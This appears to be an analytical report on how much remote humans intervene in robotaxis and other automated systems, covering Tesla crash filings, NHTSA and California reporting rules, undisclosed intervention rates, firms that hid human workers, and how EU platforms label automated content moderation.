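Tesla has reported crashes in which a remote worker was driving. In July 2025, one of its robotaxis in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor, who rides in the car to supervise it, asked for help. A remote worker took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote worker who took over drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 miles per hour. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

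In both cases the remote worker chose and carried out the movement that ended in the crash. The ADS contributed by getting stuck, which is why a person was driving by remote video. The safety monitor may also have been able to stop the car, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the monitor tried or had time.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when a Tesla had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. In the narrative Electrek quotes, Tesla uses terms for assisting, describing the ADS as "being supported remotely" and the worker as a "remote assistance operator". But Tesla also writes that the operator continued to "recover the vehicle" and made contact with a "hidden tree stump", which sounds like driving. Electrek reasonably reads it that way, though the quoted sentences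 never plainly state that the person was steering.

If the remote worker was steering, "the remote driver hit a stump" correctly identifies who moved the car but doesn't help much in preventing the next crash. Tesla calls the stump hidden, and the worker may have had no way to see it on the screen. If so, better training in steering would not have helped. Tesla could keep its cars out of dead ends, improve the worker's view, or send someone to fetch the car when the way out leads over grass.

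In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the analyst Motorhead (2026) reviewed the crash reports that Tesla and other companies file with NHTSA and found five Tesla crashes with a remote driver by November 2026. In its crash narratives, Tesla wrote that four of the cars had stopped or could not proceed before the remote worker took control, but it did not explain why the fifth needed a remote driver. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

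The count is fairly well supported for the three crashes described above, which Electrek also found in Tesla's narratives. The other two depend on Motorhead's reading of the filings, and the Houston case shows that reading them can require some interpretation.

Five of the 43 crashes that Motorhead counts for Tesla's robotaxis since July 2025 involved remote driving. That proportion does not show how dangerous remote driving is, because Tesla does not disclose how often its workers drive. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is to be expected because crash reports cover collisions. Waymo's and Zoox's reports mention no remote drivers, but remote workers may still have played a part in those companies' crashes, because Motorhead's count would not include a worker who gave bad advice before a crash.

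### How a person's crash becomes a system's crash

Tesla's reports on all five crashes marked its automated system as "verified engaged", according to Motorhead. That can be a correct answer to the question NHTSA asks, even if a person was driving.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if it meets certain thresholds of harm or damage and the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to engage the system during that period also counts. For a car with an ADS, hitting an object such as a tree stump is enough to require a report, even if the damage is small. The order did not require Waymo to report the Austin incident of 12 January because the car passed a school bus without hitting anything.

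In a hypothetical case, the ADS holds a car still behind a skip until 12 seconds before a crash. A remote worker then takes control, steers around the skip and hits a wall. The company correctly reports the ADS as engaged because it was engaged for the first 18 of the 30 seconds before impact, even though the worker drove for the last 12 seconds and chose the movement that caused the crash.

A separate field gives the type of driver or operator, but it doesn't quite establish whether a remote person was driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the published data, defines "Remote" as a person outside the vehicle who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance". The category covers someone who steered into a fence, someone who answered a question about traffic cones, and arguably someone who was available but did nothing.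 Electrek treats the "Remote" entry for Houston as Tesla telling the government that a person elsewhere was driving, but the entry alone can't show that, and the narrative is much better evidence.

Tesla did not mark a remote operator in two of the five filings. Motorhead does not identify them, but they are probably the two from Austin. Electrek reports that the Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 ADS crash reports to carry the "Remote" label, and that the earlier ones either left the field blank or listed someone in the vehicle. With a safety monitor on board, "in-vehicle" would have been true but incomplete. NHTSA's guide also has a category for crashes with both an in-vehicle and a remote operator, which would have described the Austin crashes better.

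In those two filings, only the narrative showed that a remote worker had been driving. Companies may claim only three items as confidential business information: the narrative, the version of the automation system, and whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA asks companies to mark only the words that need protection. Tesla claimed confidentiality for every narrative, and according to Electrek it was the only company filing ADS crash reports to do so. Tesla argued that publication would harm it financially. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives it had filed by then.

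The redactions hid the remote drivers from the public but not from NHTSA, which could read the full text throughout. Until May 2026, anyone else who looked up the July 2025 crash would have read that an automated car hit something with its system engaged, and would have found no mention of a remote driver. The redactions probably also made Tesla's software look worse, since they left readers to assume that it had driven into the fence by itself.

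### What thirty seconds can and cannot show

Looking back 30 seconds keeps a crash in the data even if the system disengaged just before it. Suppose a system steers towards a barrier and hands control to a person one second before impact. If companies reported only what was engaged at the moment of contact, this would appear as a human driver's crash, and a system that always disengaged before impact could have no crashes on its record.

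It also suits the purpose of the order. In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to extend the reporting programme, NHTSA says it uses the reports to find possible safety defects and crashes that need follow-up. A car that repeatedly gets stuck and needs someone to drive it out may have a defect, even if that person is driving when it crashes. On that view, it was right to record Tesla's five crashes as involving an engaged system.

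NHTSA sorts the crashes in its public charts by the type of automation system engaged beforehand, so a crash with a remote driver at the controls appears among the ADS crashes. Anyone who divides those crashes by miles driven to get the software's crash rate is attributing some human steering to the software. Removing the five crashes as human error would ignore the software's part in them, because in at least four the car had already stopped or could not go on without help.

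The window can also exclude crashes during remote driving. If a worker has been driving with the ADS off for more than 30 seconds, a crash falls outside the order, however bad it is. At 2 miles per hour, a car covers about 27 metres in that time, so a slow recovery from a long dead end could easily exceed the limit. Tesla's five crashes may all have happened soon after the handover, or Tesla may treat its system as still engaged while a person drives, which would keep longer recoveries in the data too. It is unclear from the accounts of its filings which is true, so five may be close to the full number or only the number that happened soon after a handover.

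NHTSA could remove most of the ambiguity by asking who was performing the driving task at impact and how many seconds earlier control had last switched. But its 2025 amendment reduced the number of fields and other requirements, and the agency now estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. Adding the two questions would increase that work slightly. A company that switches control between a person and a car presumably knows when it did so, and it already has to check to answer the 30-second question.

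## How often do people step in, and what do companies disclose?

Tesla's five crashes show that remote driving can go wrong, but not how often people drive remotely. To know that, an outsider would need an intervention rate, which is the number of times people step in divided by a stated amount of activity, such as miles, trips or tasks. In 2026 Senator Markey asked seven self-driving companies for their intervention rates, and none gave him a figure.

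### The question nobody answered

Senator Edward J. Markey sent each of the seven companies 14 questions on 3 February. In question 1(c), he asked how often remote assistance sessions occur, for instance per mile or per trip, and what proportion lead to human input that alters the car's driving plan. All seven companies replied, but they refused to answer this question. His office made that refusal its first finding and argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

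The letters released with Interiano's give different reasons for omitting the rate, and some give none. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies" and that it was confident in its procedures. Nuro said that details in a public reply could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal confidential information. Tesla skipped question 1(c) and said at the end of its letter that some answers would expose trade secrets. Motional and Zoox described their remote assistance without giving a rate or a reason for omitting it.

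May Mobility claimed confidentiality too, but also argued that the numbers could mislead people. It said that its rate keeps changing as its technology improves, and that companies' figures are not comparable because no standard defines them. This is a fair objection to ranking companies by a single number, but a weaker reason for withholding the number, since a company can publish its definition with it.

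Waymo gave the fullest explanation. It tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan staffing, and it says improvements to its ADS have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, but it declined to give the number. Waymo argued that the raw count is not material to understanding how well the ADS performs, partly because the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers. It also argued that the data would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress.

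These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the count reveals little about the ADS, competitors would not learn much from it. Waymo has a stronger case for withholding details, since a breakdown by city and hour could show rivals where its cars struggle. A single yearly average would reveal far less and would have answered the first half of the senator's question.

Motional did offer one statistic, the share of its remote interactions that involved unusual stationary obstacles, which fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. Without a rate of remote interactions, nobody outside Motional can tell whether its cars came to need much less help. Suppose they needed help 100 times in some period of 2022, 90 of them for stationary obstacles. A 6% share could mean that the total fell to about 11, if the other ten requests stayed constant, or that the total stayed at 100 while requests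 of other kinds grew from 10 to 94.

Some observers think the senator's office made too much of this. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026), the transport writer Andrew Miller points out that Waymo had publicly described its remote workers in 2024, so nobody had caught the company hiding them. But he thinks the industry's reluctance to draw attention to them is a problem. Both points seem right. Anyone who read company blogs could know that remote assistance existed, but its frequency was not public.

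### Two figures from Cruise

The most informative public figures come from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that no longer runs robotaxis. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise suspended its driverless service, the *New York Times* cited two people familiar with the operation in reporting that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time.

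The two figures can both be true, even though one makes the cars sound dependent and the other makes them sound nearly self-sufficient. The newspaper counted sessions, while Vogt measured time. A car averaging 10 miles per hour in city traffic takes 15 to 30 minutes to cover 2.5 to 5 miles. Between 2 and 4% of that time is 18 to 72 seconds, a plausible length for a remote session.

Vogt also objected that the newspaper's figure counted every session a car opened. He wrote that many sessions ended before a worker looked at anything, because the cars requested help before it was clear they needed it. Waymo made the same point to Senator Markey more than two years later. The objection is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive if either company had published how many sessions a worker contributed to.

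Staffing figures varied just as widely. The *New York Times* put Cruise's operations staff at 1.5 workers per vehicle, while Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The *Times* figure covered operations staff in general, not just remote assistants. If each car was in a session 2 to 4% of the time, an assistant with 15 to 20 cars would have been busy for 30 to 80% of a shift.

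### What Waymo's staffing can and cannot show

According to Waymo, roughly 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, supporting a fleet that drove over four million miles a week. That makes 70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 agent-hours a week, so the fleet drove about 340 miles for each hour of agent time.

To get from there to a rate, one has to know how busy the agents are and how long a request takes. Waymo has published neither figure precisely. If agents are busy half the time and each request takes 30 seconds, an agent handles 60 requests an hour, which is one for every 5.7 miles. If they are busy 30% of the time and each request takes three minutes, an agent handles six an hour, or one for every 57 miles. Other assumptions give other answers:

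| Share of time agents are busy | Agent time per request | Miles per request |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds | 1.9 |
| 50% | 30 seconds | 5.7 |
| 30% | 30 seconds | 9.4 |
| 50% | 3 minutes | 34 |
| 30% | 3 minutes | 57 |

Waymo's vehicles average roughly ten miles per ride, including empty miles. One request per 5.7 miles would mean nearly two per ride, while one per 57 miles would mean one about every six rides. The same 70 agents could support either rate, though a passenger would probably regard the two as quite different services.

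Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds, which favours the top rows of the table. However, the 70 agents include its Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, police officers and tow trucks, and this work can take much longer. Waymo also needs spare capacity for surges like the one during the San Francisco power cut, so its agents may be idle for much of a quiet night.

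The calculation also misses requests that use no agent time. If the ADS settled 80% of its requests before any agent looked at them, one answered request per 5.7 miles would mean one sent request per 1.1 miles. Staffing figures put some limit on how much human attention the fleet can receive, but they barely constrain the number of requests it sends.

### What a usable rate must specify

A rate of remote assistance is meaningful only if its publisher explains what it counts. For example, a robotaxi might drive 200 miles in ten hours and send 20 requests for help. The car resolves 14 of them itself, and remote workers answer the other six. Two of those answers are about whether the cabin is clean, three confirm what the car was already going to do, and one sends it down a different street.

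That car sent a help request every 10 miles on average. It received an answer every 33 miles, an answer about driving every 50 miles, and an answer that changed its plan once in 200 miles. If the six answers took three minutes in total, the car was assisted for 0.5% of the time. A company and a critic could choose different figures from this list, and both would be accurate.

The publisher also has to specify who started each exchange. At Tesla, either the ADS or a rider can request help. May Mobility's letter refers to the rate at which its team "initiates sessions", and Zoox says its staff monitor the robotaxis but provide guidance only when a car requests it. A worker who steps in uninvited may have noticed a danger that the software missed, whereas a request from the car at least shows that the software recognised a difficulty. A single total that combines the two doesn't show how often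 workers stepped in uninvited, and those cases matter most for safety.

A fleet's rate of help requests can change because of where it drives, even if the cars themselves don't change. Suppose a fleet drives a million city miles with one request every 10 miles, then adds a million freeway miles with one every 100. The overall rate improves from one per 10 miles to about one per 18, although the cars need just as much help in the city as before. A useful disclosure would therefore give separate rates for each type of road, and preferably for different weather and times of day. It would also report unusual days separately, since a yearly average could hide an afternoon when hundreds of cars asked for help at once.

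Duration matters because a five-second confirmation and a ten-minute rescue both count as one intervention. But time alone is a poor substitute for a count. In the Austin exchange, a remote worker needed very little time to type "No", so a measure based on minutes would give it almost no weight.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the human input changed the outcome. Senator Markey came close by asking about input that "alters the vehicle's driving plan", but this wording misses some cases. If a car plans to drive on and is only waiting for confirmation, a worker who confirms has not altered the plan, but the car would not have moved at that moment without the reply. The exchange in Austin could have been such a case, and a company could count it correctly only if it knew what the car would have done without the reply.

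### Rare help can still be essential

A fleet that rarely needs remote help may still depend heavily on it, because dependence is a matter of what would happen without that help. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and needs help once every 1,000 miles, and a car that gets no help blocks the road until someone collects it. Without remote workers, the fleet would block a road 4,000 times a week, which a city would probably not tolerate for long.

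Cars could also ask for help often without depending on it much. A company might program its cars to seek confirmation at every unusual junction, even where they would nearly always have chosen correctly, and it could then remove most of the requests with little effect. Waymo's checks at unlit traffic lights seem to have been partly like this, since the company later decided that its cars could manage with fewer. The senator's office is therefore too quick to treat frequent help as evidence that the cars "rely heavily" on it.

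A company could measure how much its cars depend on remote help by replaying a sample of past requests in simulation without the worker's reply. It would record how many cars resolved the situation safely, how many stopped in a bad place and how many did something dangerous. The results would only be approximate, because simulated road users may not react as real ones would, but they would still be more informative than a count of requests.

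### Why publishing a rate could backfire

When a car's software is uncertain, requesting help is usually the right response. Miller argues that the alternatives are worse, because a car that can't request help will either stop and block traffic or proceed with unwarranted confidence. Even Markey (2026), in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices, granted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard.

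Publicly ranking companies by requests per mile would reward those whose cars request help less often, and the easiest way to reduce requests is to lower the confidence threshold below which a car requests help. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations in which the software estimates a 90% chance that its chosen action is right, and suppose this estimate is accurate. If cars request help whenever confidence is below 95%, remote workers handle all 1,000 cases, and workers who are right 99% of the time make about ten mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 85% would eliminate these requests and improve the company's published rate, but the cars would make about 100 mistakes.

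This is a serious objection to publishing the rate by itself. However, companies already have a reason to reduce requests, because each one takes up the time of a worker they pay, and publishing the rate would strengthen that incentive. Requiring companies to publish the number of traffic violations, blocked roads and wrong answers alongside the rate could weaken it, because a company that had merely stopped its cars from asking would look worse on those measures.

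Companies could also give the figures to a regulator in confidence. Waymo told the senator that, "without legal assurance of proper protections", it would not put such data in a letter that might be published, and Tesla offered to discuss other ways of addressing his concerns. A confidential report would remove most of the pressure to look good in public, and it would answer the trade-secret objection. But the public would have to trust the regulator to act on what it learned.

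### California's old measure and its new ones

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars in the state to publish a measure of human intervention. They filed yearly reports of "disengagements", occasions when the car left autonomous mode. Journalists divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. The state abolished these reports in its 2026 rules.

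The measure had several faults. A company looked worse if its test drivers were nervous and took over early, so the ranking could penalise caution. Companies also had some discretion over which takeovers to report, and they could improve their figures by testing on easy roads. The reports covered only testing, so they left out a growing share of the driving as Waymo's commercial service expanded. The California DMV concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports did not provide meaningful safety insights because they included precautionary and routine interventions.

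Disengagement reports were even less useful for measuring remote assistance. A car that receives advice from a remote worker stays in autonomous mode, so the advice doesn't count as a disengagement. A company whose cars received advice at every junction could have reported no disengagements.

The new rules, which California approved on 28 April 2026, replace disengagement data with other measures. Companies must report system failures, vehicle immobilisations, hard braking, miles travelled and more information about collisions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The measures the department names do not include the number of remote assistance requests.

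A "system failure" here means a malfunction or degradation that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report one only when a test driver takes over because of it. The narrower definition excludes most of the routine takeovers that made the old figures hard to interpret. But a driverless car has no test driver, so this measure can't show how often a commercial robotaxi needed a person.

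ImmobilisCounts of immobilisations come closer to measuring how often people step in, because they cover driverless cars, but they exclude any car that starts moving again on a remote assistant's advice. The data therefore omit successful remote assistance, as well as any case where wrong advice set a car moving without a crash. A company reporting under these measures would probably record an exchange like the one in Austin only as additional miles, unless the car braked hard.

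California could fill part of this gap case by case. The DMV can now demand information about specific incidents on public roads, and police officers can issue a notice to a company whose car commits a moving violation. The state might use these powers to learn what a worker told a car during an incident. They would not show how often cars request help, but the state could calculate that rate from the mileage reports if it also counted requests.

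### What followed in Washington

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the companies' letters on 31 March and announced that he would soon introduce a bill on remote workers' location, qualifications and transmission delays, with "robust reporting requirements". In a June statement on a related letter about Tesla, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) listed his vehicle-safety bills, none of which covered remote operators. As of early December, there is no public sign of such a bill. His AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January before his investigation began, would require reports of miles, unplanned stoppages and injuries. An unplanned stoppage might involve a remote worker, but the reports would not count requests that a car sends while moving.

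There is also no public sign that NHTSA replied to the senator or opened the industry-wide investigation he requested. The agency has asked Waymo about remote assistance as part of its school bus inquiry, and it has begun to revise its federal guidance. In a speech to engineers, NHTSA's leadership invited comments on draft chapters, including one on remote assistance, through a public docket that will stay open for a year. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes this as the first update to the guidance since 2017. The 2017 version was voluntary. If the new one is too, it could recommend that companies keep or share an intervention rate but could not require them to.

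NHTSA also plans binding standards for how self-driving cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests could show whether a car stops for a school bus, but they would show how much the car depends on people only if the testers controlled whether it could call for help.

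A House committee has gone further on lorries and buses, approving the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, by the lawyers Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), summarises the bill's rules for remote staff, though despite the title, the bill had cleared only the committee at the time of writing. It would require remote drivers of commercial vehicles to hold the proper licence and work in the United States, and it would count time spent monitoring such a vehicle as driving time. Companies would presumably have to log those hours, which would give regulators a measure of human attention, but not of how often it made a difference.

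The bill would also set up a committee to recommend how many vehicles one remote person may be responsible for and what data companies must keep. A limit on vehicles per person is easy to enforce, but as Waymo's figures illustrate, intervention rates can differ widely at the same ratio. The committee would need data on assistance requests to know whether its limit was sensible.

### Products that hid their workers

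Robotaxi companies admit that they use remote workers but don't disclose how often those workers step in. Some other companies have misled investors about how much of the work people were doing. In those cases, customers or investors thought that software was making decisions that people actually made.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system, Presto Voice, that takes drive-through orders. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors between 2021 and 2023. The company at first failed to disclose that another firm owned and operated the speech recognition in its product. After introducing its own version, Presto claimed to have eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders through that version required human intervention. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed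 no fine, partly because of the company's financial condition.

Presto's case also shows how much an intervention rate depends on what counts as intervention. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that remote workers, some of them in the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. Presto had advertised that its system handled over 95% of orders without human intervention, and had then reworded the claim to refer to restaurant staff. Both percentages could be accurate under the new wording, since remote workers are not restaurant staff. That definition might satisfy a restaurant owner who cares only about local wages, but an investor trying to judge whether the software works would need a figure that also counts help from remote workers.

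The allegations about Nate, a shopping app, are more extreme. Nate offered to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap, and its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil case. The prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors the app used AI to make purchases without human intervention except in unusual cases. They say its automation rate was effectively zero and that workers at a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

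If the allegations are correct, a customer who received the wrong shoes might have blamed a software error when a person had typed the wrong size. The app's investors would have had even more trouble discovering that people were completing purchases, because a purchase looks the same to the customer whoever completes it. An observer can see a robotaxi hesitate in the road, but an online order might be slow for many reasons.

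An auditor needs evidence beyond the company's own word to check a claimed automation rate. Records of workers' log-ins, payments to call centres and the time between a request and its completion could all help. Wages can be especially informative when the claim is extreme. If a company says software completes nearly every order but pays hundreds of people to process orders, its wage bill is a reason to doubt the claim. Wages would be much weaker evidence about Waymo, which openly employs remote workers and whose staffing is compatible with a wide range of automation rates.

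The robot maker 1X has been more open. When it began taking orders for its humanoid home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it told buyers that the robot would not know how to do every chore. Owners could schedule a time for a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely through an unfamiliar chore, which would also produce data for the robot to learn from. In a demonstration for the *Wall Street Journal* around that time, a person operated the robot throughout.

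Scheduling makes attribution easier in at least one respect. An owner who has booked a remote session knows that a person may be controlling the robot's hands during that hour, and whom to ask if it drops a plate. The owner may still not know which movements the operator chose and which the software generated, especially if control changes partway through a chore.

Openness about individual sessions also does not provide an intervention rate. To judge how far NEO can work alone, a buyer would need to know what share of chores it completes without an operator, and which chores those are. Both should change over time if the training works. Motional similarly told Senator Markey that its workers' corrections can become training data, which should reduce the need for help. Publishing intervention rates over several years, using the same definition throughout, would be a good way for both companies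 to show that people are stepping in less.

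## Who decides when software flags a post and a person reviews it?

Unlike robotaxi companies, which can keep their intervention rates private, social media platforms in the European Union must disclose their use of software in decisions about posts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to state whether software found each post they remove or restrict and whether software made the decision. Platforms have filed billions of these statements since September 2023, but the statements often leave it unclear who decided, because the official form does not distinguish between the ways people and software share the work.

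### From flag to appeal

A post usually enters a moderation system when a user reports it or software detects it. Some detection software compares a file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known material. Other software, called a classifier, learns from past examples and scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) explains that platforms find terrorist and copyrighted material mostly by matching hashes, while hateful posts may need both software and human review.

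The platform then compares the score with thresholds that its staff have set. Suppose software removes every post that scores above 0.95 without human review, sends those between 0.6 and 0.95 to reviewers, and leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. Reviewers then decide only about reported posts and those in the middle band, and whoever set the thresholds determined how wide that band is.

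The order of the review queue also affects how much a reviewer can prevent. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to prioritize posts for review by their severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. A low-priority post may reach most of its audience before a reviewer opens it. The reviewer can still remove it, but by then the software's ranking has largely determined how many people see it.

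When a reviewer at Meta finds a violation, the reviewer's label also becomes training data for the software and can influence later automatic removals. The platform notifies the user, who can appeal. A few of Meta's cases go on to the Oversight Board, a partly independent body of experts that Meta set up to review its decisions.

One post passed through nearly all of these stages, though very few get this much attention. In May 2023, a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged for their part in a political crisis. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, and Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement. One human reviewer found a violation and another found none. Meta's policy specialists then decided to leave the video up, and the Oversight Board agreed in 2024. Software flagged the video for review, but identifiable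 people made the decision.

### One label, eight thousand copies

Attribution is harder when one human judgement leads to many removals. Suppose a reviewer labels a photograph in one post a violation. The platform stores the photograph's hash, and its software removes 8,000 copies from other people's posts. The reviewer may have made one decision that covered every copy, or the software may have made 8,000 decisions of its own.

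There is a good argument for calling the removal of all the copies one human decision. The software only matched copies of the same file and did not assess what the photograph showed. If the reviewer had approved the photograph, all the copies would have stayed up. The argument is most convincing for material that is unlawful wherever it appears, such as images of child sexual abuse.

But the reviewer saw only one post, and copies of the image appear in posts with different captions and purposes. A portrait of a terrorist leader might appear in a recruitment message, a news report and a joke at his expense. If the reviewer saw only the recruitment message, nobody has considered whether the news report should be removed. Platforms often also want to catch cropped or slightly altered copies, so somebody has to choose how similar two images must be to count as a match. A version with "this is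 a fake" written across it could still match.

The answer should depend on why the reviewer removed the first post. If the image alone was the reason, it applies equally to every copy, and it is fair to say that a person decided. If the reason depended on the caption or the account, the software has extended the decision to cases the reviewer never judged. It also matters whether the reviewer knew what the label would do. The remote worker in the Austin school bus case may have thought of "No" as a description rather than an instruction, and a reviewer may similarly think they are removing only one post.

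The choice greatly affects the statistics. A platform can report that a person decided 100% of the removals if it attributes every copy to the reviewer, but only about 0.01% if it counts just the posts a person looked at. If the label was wrong, the same event counts as either one human mistake or 8,000 software mistakes.

### Two fields on a form

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the platform did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. Platforms also file a version without personal data in a public database run by the European Commission.

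Two of the database's mandatory fields concern automation. "Automated detection" takes yes or no. "Automated decision" takes one of three values: fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The technical guide for platforms, the European Commission's *API and Schema*, lists these options without defining "partially". Some common situations therefore fit more than one answer:

| What happened | Automated detection | Automated decision |
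|---|---|---|
| A user reports a post and a reviewer removes it | No | Not automated |
| A classifier removes a post by itself | Yes | Fully |
| A classifier flags a post and a reviewer decides | Yes | Not automated, or partially |
| A reviewer confirms the software's proposed removal | Yes | Partially, or not automated |
| Software removes copies of an image that a reviewer labelled | Yes, or no | Partially, or fully |

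"Partially automated" can describe both a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a difficult post with a classifier's score on the screen and one who approves a list of proposed removals without reading it. The form has no field for the length of the review, and outsiders can't work it out because the form records dates but not times. They also can't look at the post to judge how hard the decision was, because the database excludes the moderated content for privacy reasons, as Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) note in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*.

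### The first audits

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. They compared the statements with the transparency reports in which each platform summarises its own moderation.

The other main audit, *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), covered a shorter period but more kinds of platform, including shops, app stores and booking sites. It examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, of which Google Shopping filed 52.2%. The researchers also compared the form with the law and found that only eight of the form's 33 content fields were mandatory in every case, which left platforms considerable discretion over what to disclose.

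Platforms gave very different accounts of their automation. In the 100-day data, TikTok marked 92% of its statements as fully automated in both detection and decision, while YouTube marked 28%. X, formerly Twitter, declared no automation. Some of this difference probably reflects how the platforms actually work, but comparison with their own reports suggests that much of it comes from how they filled in the form.

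In its transparency reports for late April to September 2023, Meta said it had automatically removed 46.68 million pieces of content on Facebook (93.94% of all removals) and 75.11 million on Instagram (98.44%). Yet neither platform marked any statement in the database as a fully automated decision, and they marked most as partially automated. The reports and the database data overlap by only a few days, but Meta is very unlikely to have stopped removing posts automatically just as the database opened.

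Meta says it uses human reviewers to assess the accuracy of its automated systems, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that it counted this as human involvement in the decisions. They rightly disagree with that approach, because no person takes part when the software removes a particular post. Reviewers who check a sample of removals are supervising the software, and their findings may lead Meta to change a threshold, but they do not decide the cases outside the sample. If they did, "fully automated" would apply only to software that nobody checked.

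X's figures conflict even more sharply. In its report for late August to October 2023, X attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its two million actions on accounts to automated means. In the database, it declared every decision manual and dated each one to the day the offending content appeared. Reviewers could handle some posts that quickly, but hardly all. Speed is a useful check because Papaevangelou and Votta found that automation was strongly correlated with faster enforcement in 439 million statements from the first four months.

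Platforms do not consistently exaggerate the human role in the database. TikTok reported removing 45% of non-advertising content automatically in September 2023, but the corresponding share in the database was 95%, which made the human role look smaller. Different periods and counting methods may explain part of the gap. Confusion about what the fields mean seems at least as plausible as a deliberate attempt to look more or less automated.

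### What the 2026 reports changed

These results come from the database's first months, and the Commission has since tried to make the reporting more uniform. Since 1 July 2025, platforms have had to use common templates for their transparency reports. The Commission revised the database on the same day so that its categories would match. The changelog in the Commission's guide lists changes to the categories and keywords for violations, but none to either automation field.

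The first reports under the new templates cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared them with the 630.27 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in those six months. Meta again reported extensive automated moderation while marking no statement as fully automated. X still declared nearly all its decisions manual, though it still made them almost instantly.

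Common templates did make it easier to see how many decisions were missing from one source or the other. The 2026 audit compared the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms and conditions:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
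| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

For YouTube's user content, the database holds about one such action for every 176 in the company's report. A better definition of "partially automated" would not reduce this gap. Trujillo and colleagues caution that one cannot tell from the mismatches what caused them or which source is more accurate.

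Pinterest's figures may be a real example of the problem with copies. It marked 99% of its statements as manual detection followed by a partially automated decision, but its transparency report described very high levels of solely automated moderation. In its reports, Pinterest has used "hybrid" for cases where a person decides that one post, or "pin", breaks a rule and software applies that decision to matching pins. If most of its removals happen this way, either label is defensible. This might also explain why the median pin was 372 days old when Pinterest acted on it, since software can search years of old pins once a person has labelled an image. The 2026 audit treats the figures as puzzling and does not test this explanation.

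The templates also require platforms to publish how well their software performs. Precision is the share of the software's findings of a violation that are correct, and recall is the share of actual violations that it finds. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for adverts but only 0.15% for users' content, which probably means it measured the two differently.

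The precision figure that seems to justify letting software act alone depends on who decides what counts as correct. If a platform uses its reviewers' judgements as the standard, and those reviewers tend to accept whatever the software proposes, the software will look more precise than it is. Published figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the people checking the software saw its findings before judging the posts themselves.

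Meta's choice of label also affects the overall share of statements reported as fully automated. An undated snapshot on the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion statements over 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. Facebook and Instagram together filed about 237 million statements in the second half of 2025. If their volume was similar during the snapshot period, labeling all their statements as fully automated would raise the overall share from 43% to about 49%.

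### When does a person count as taking part?

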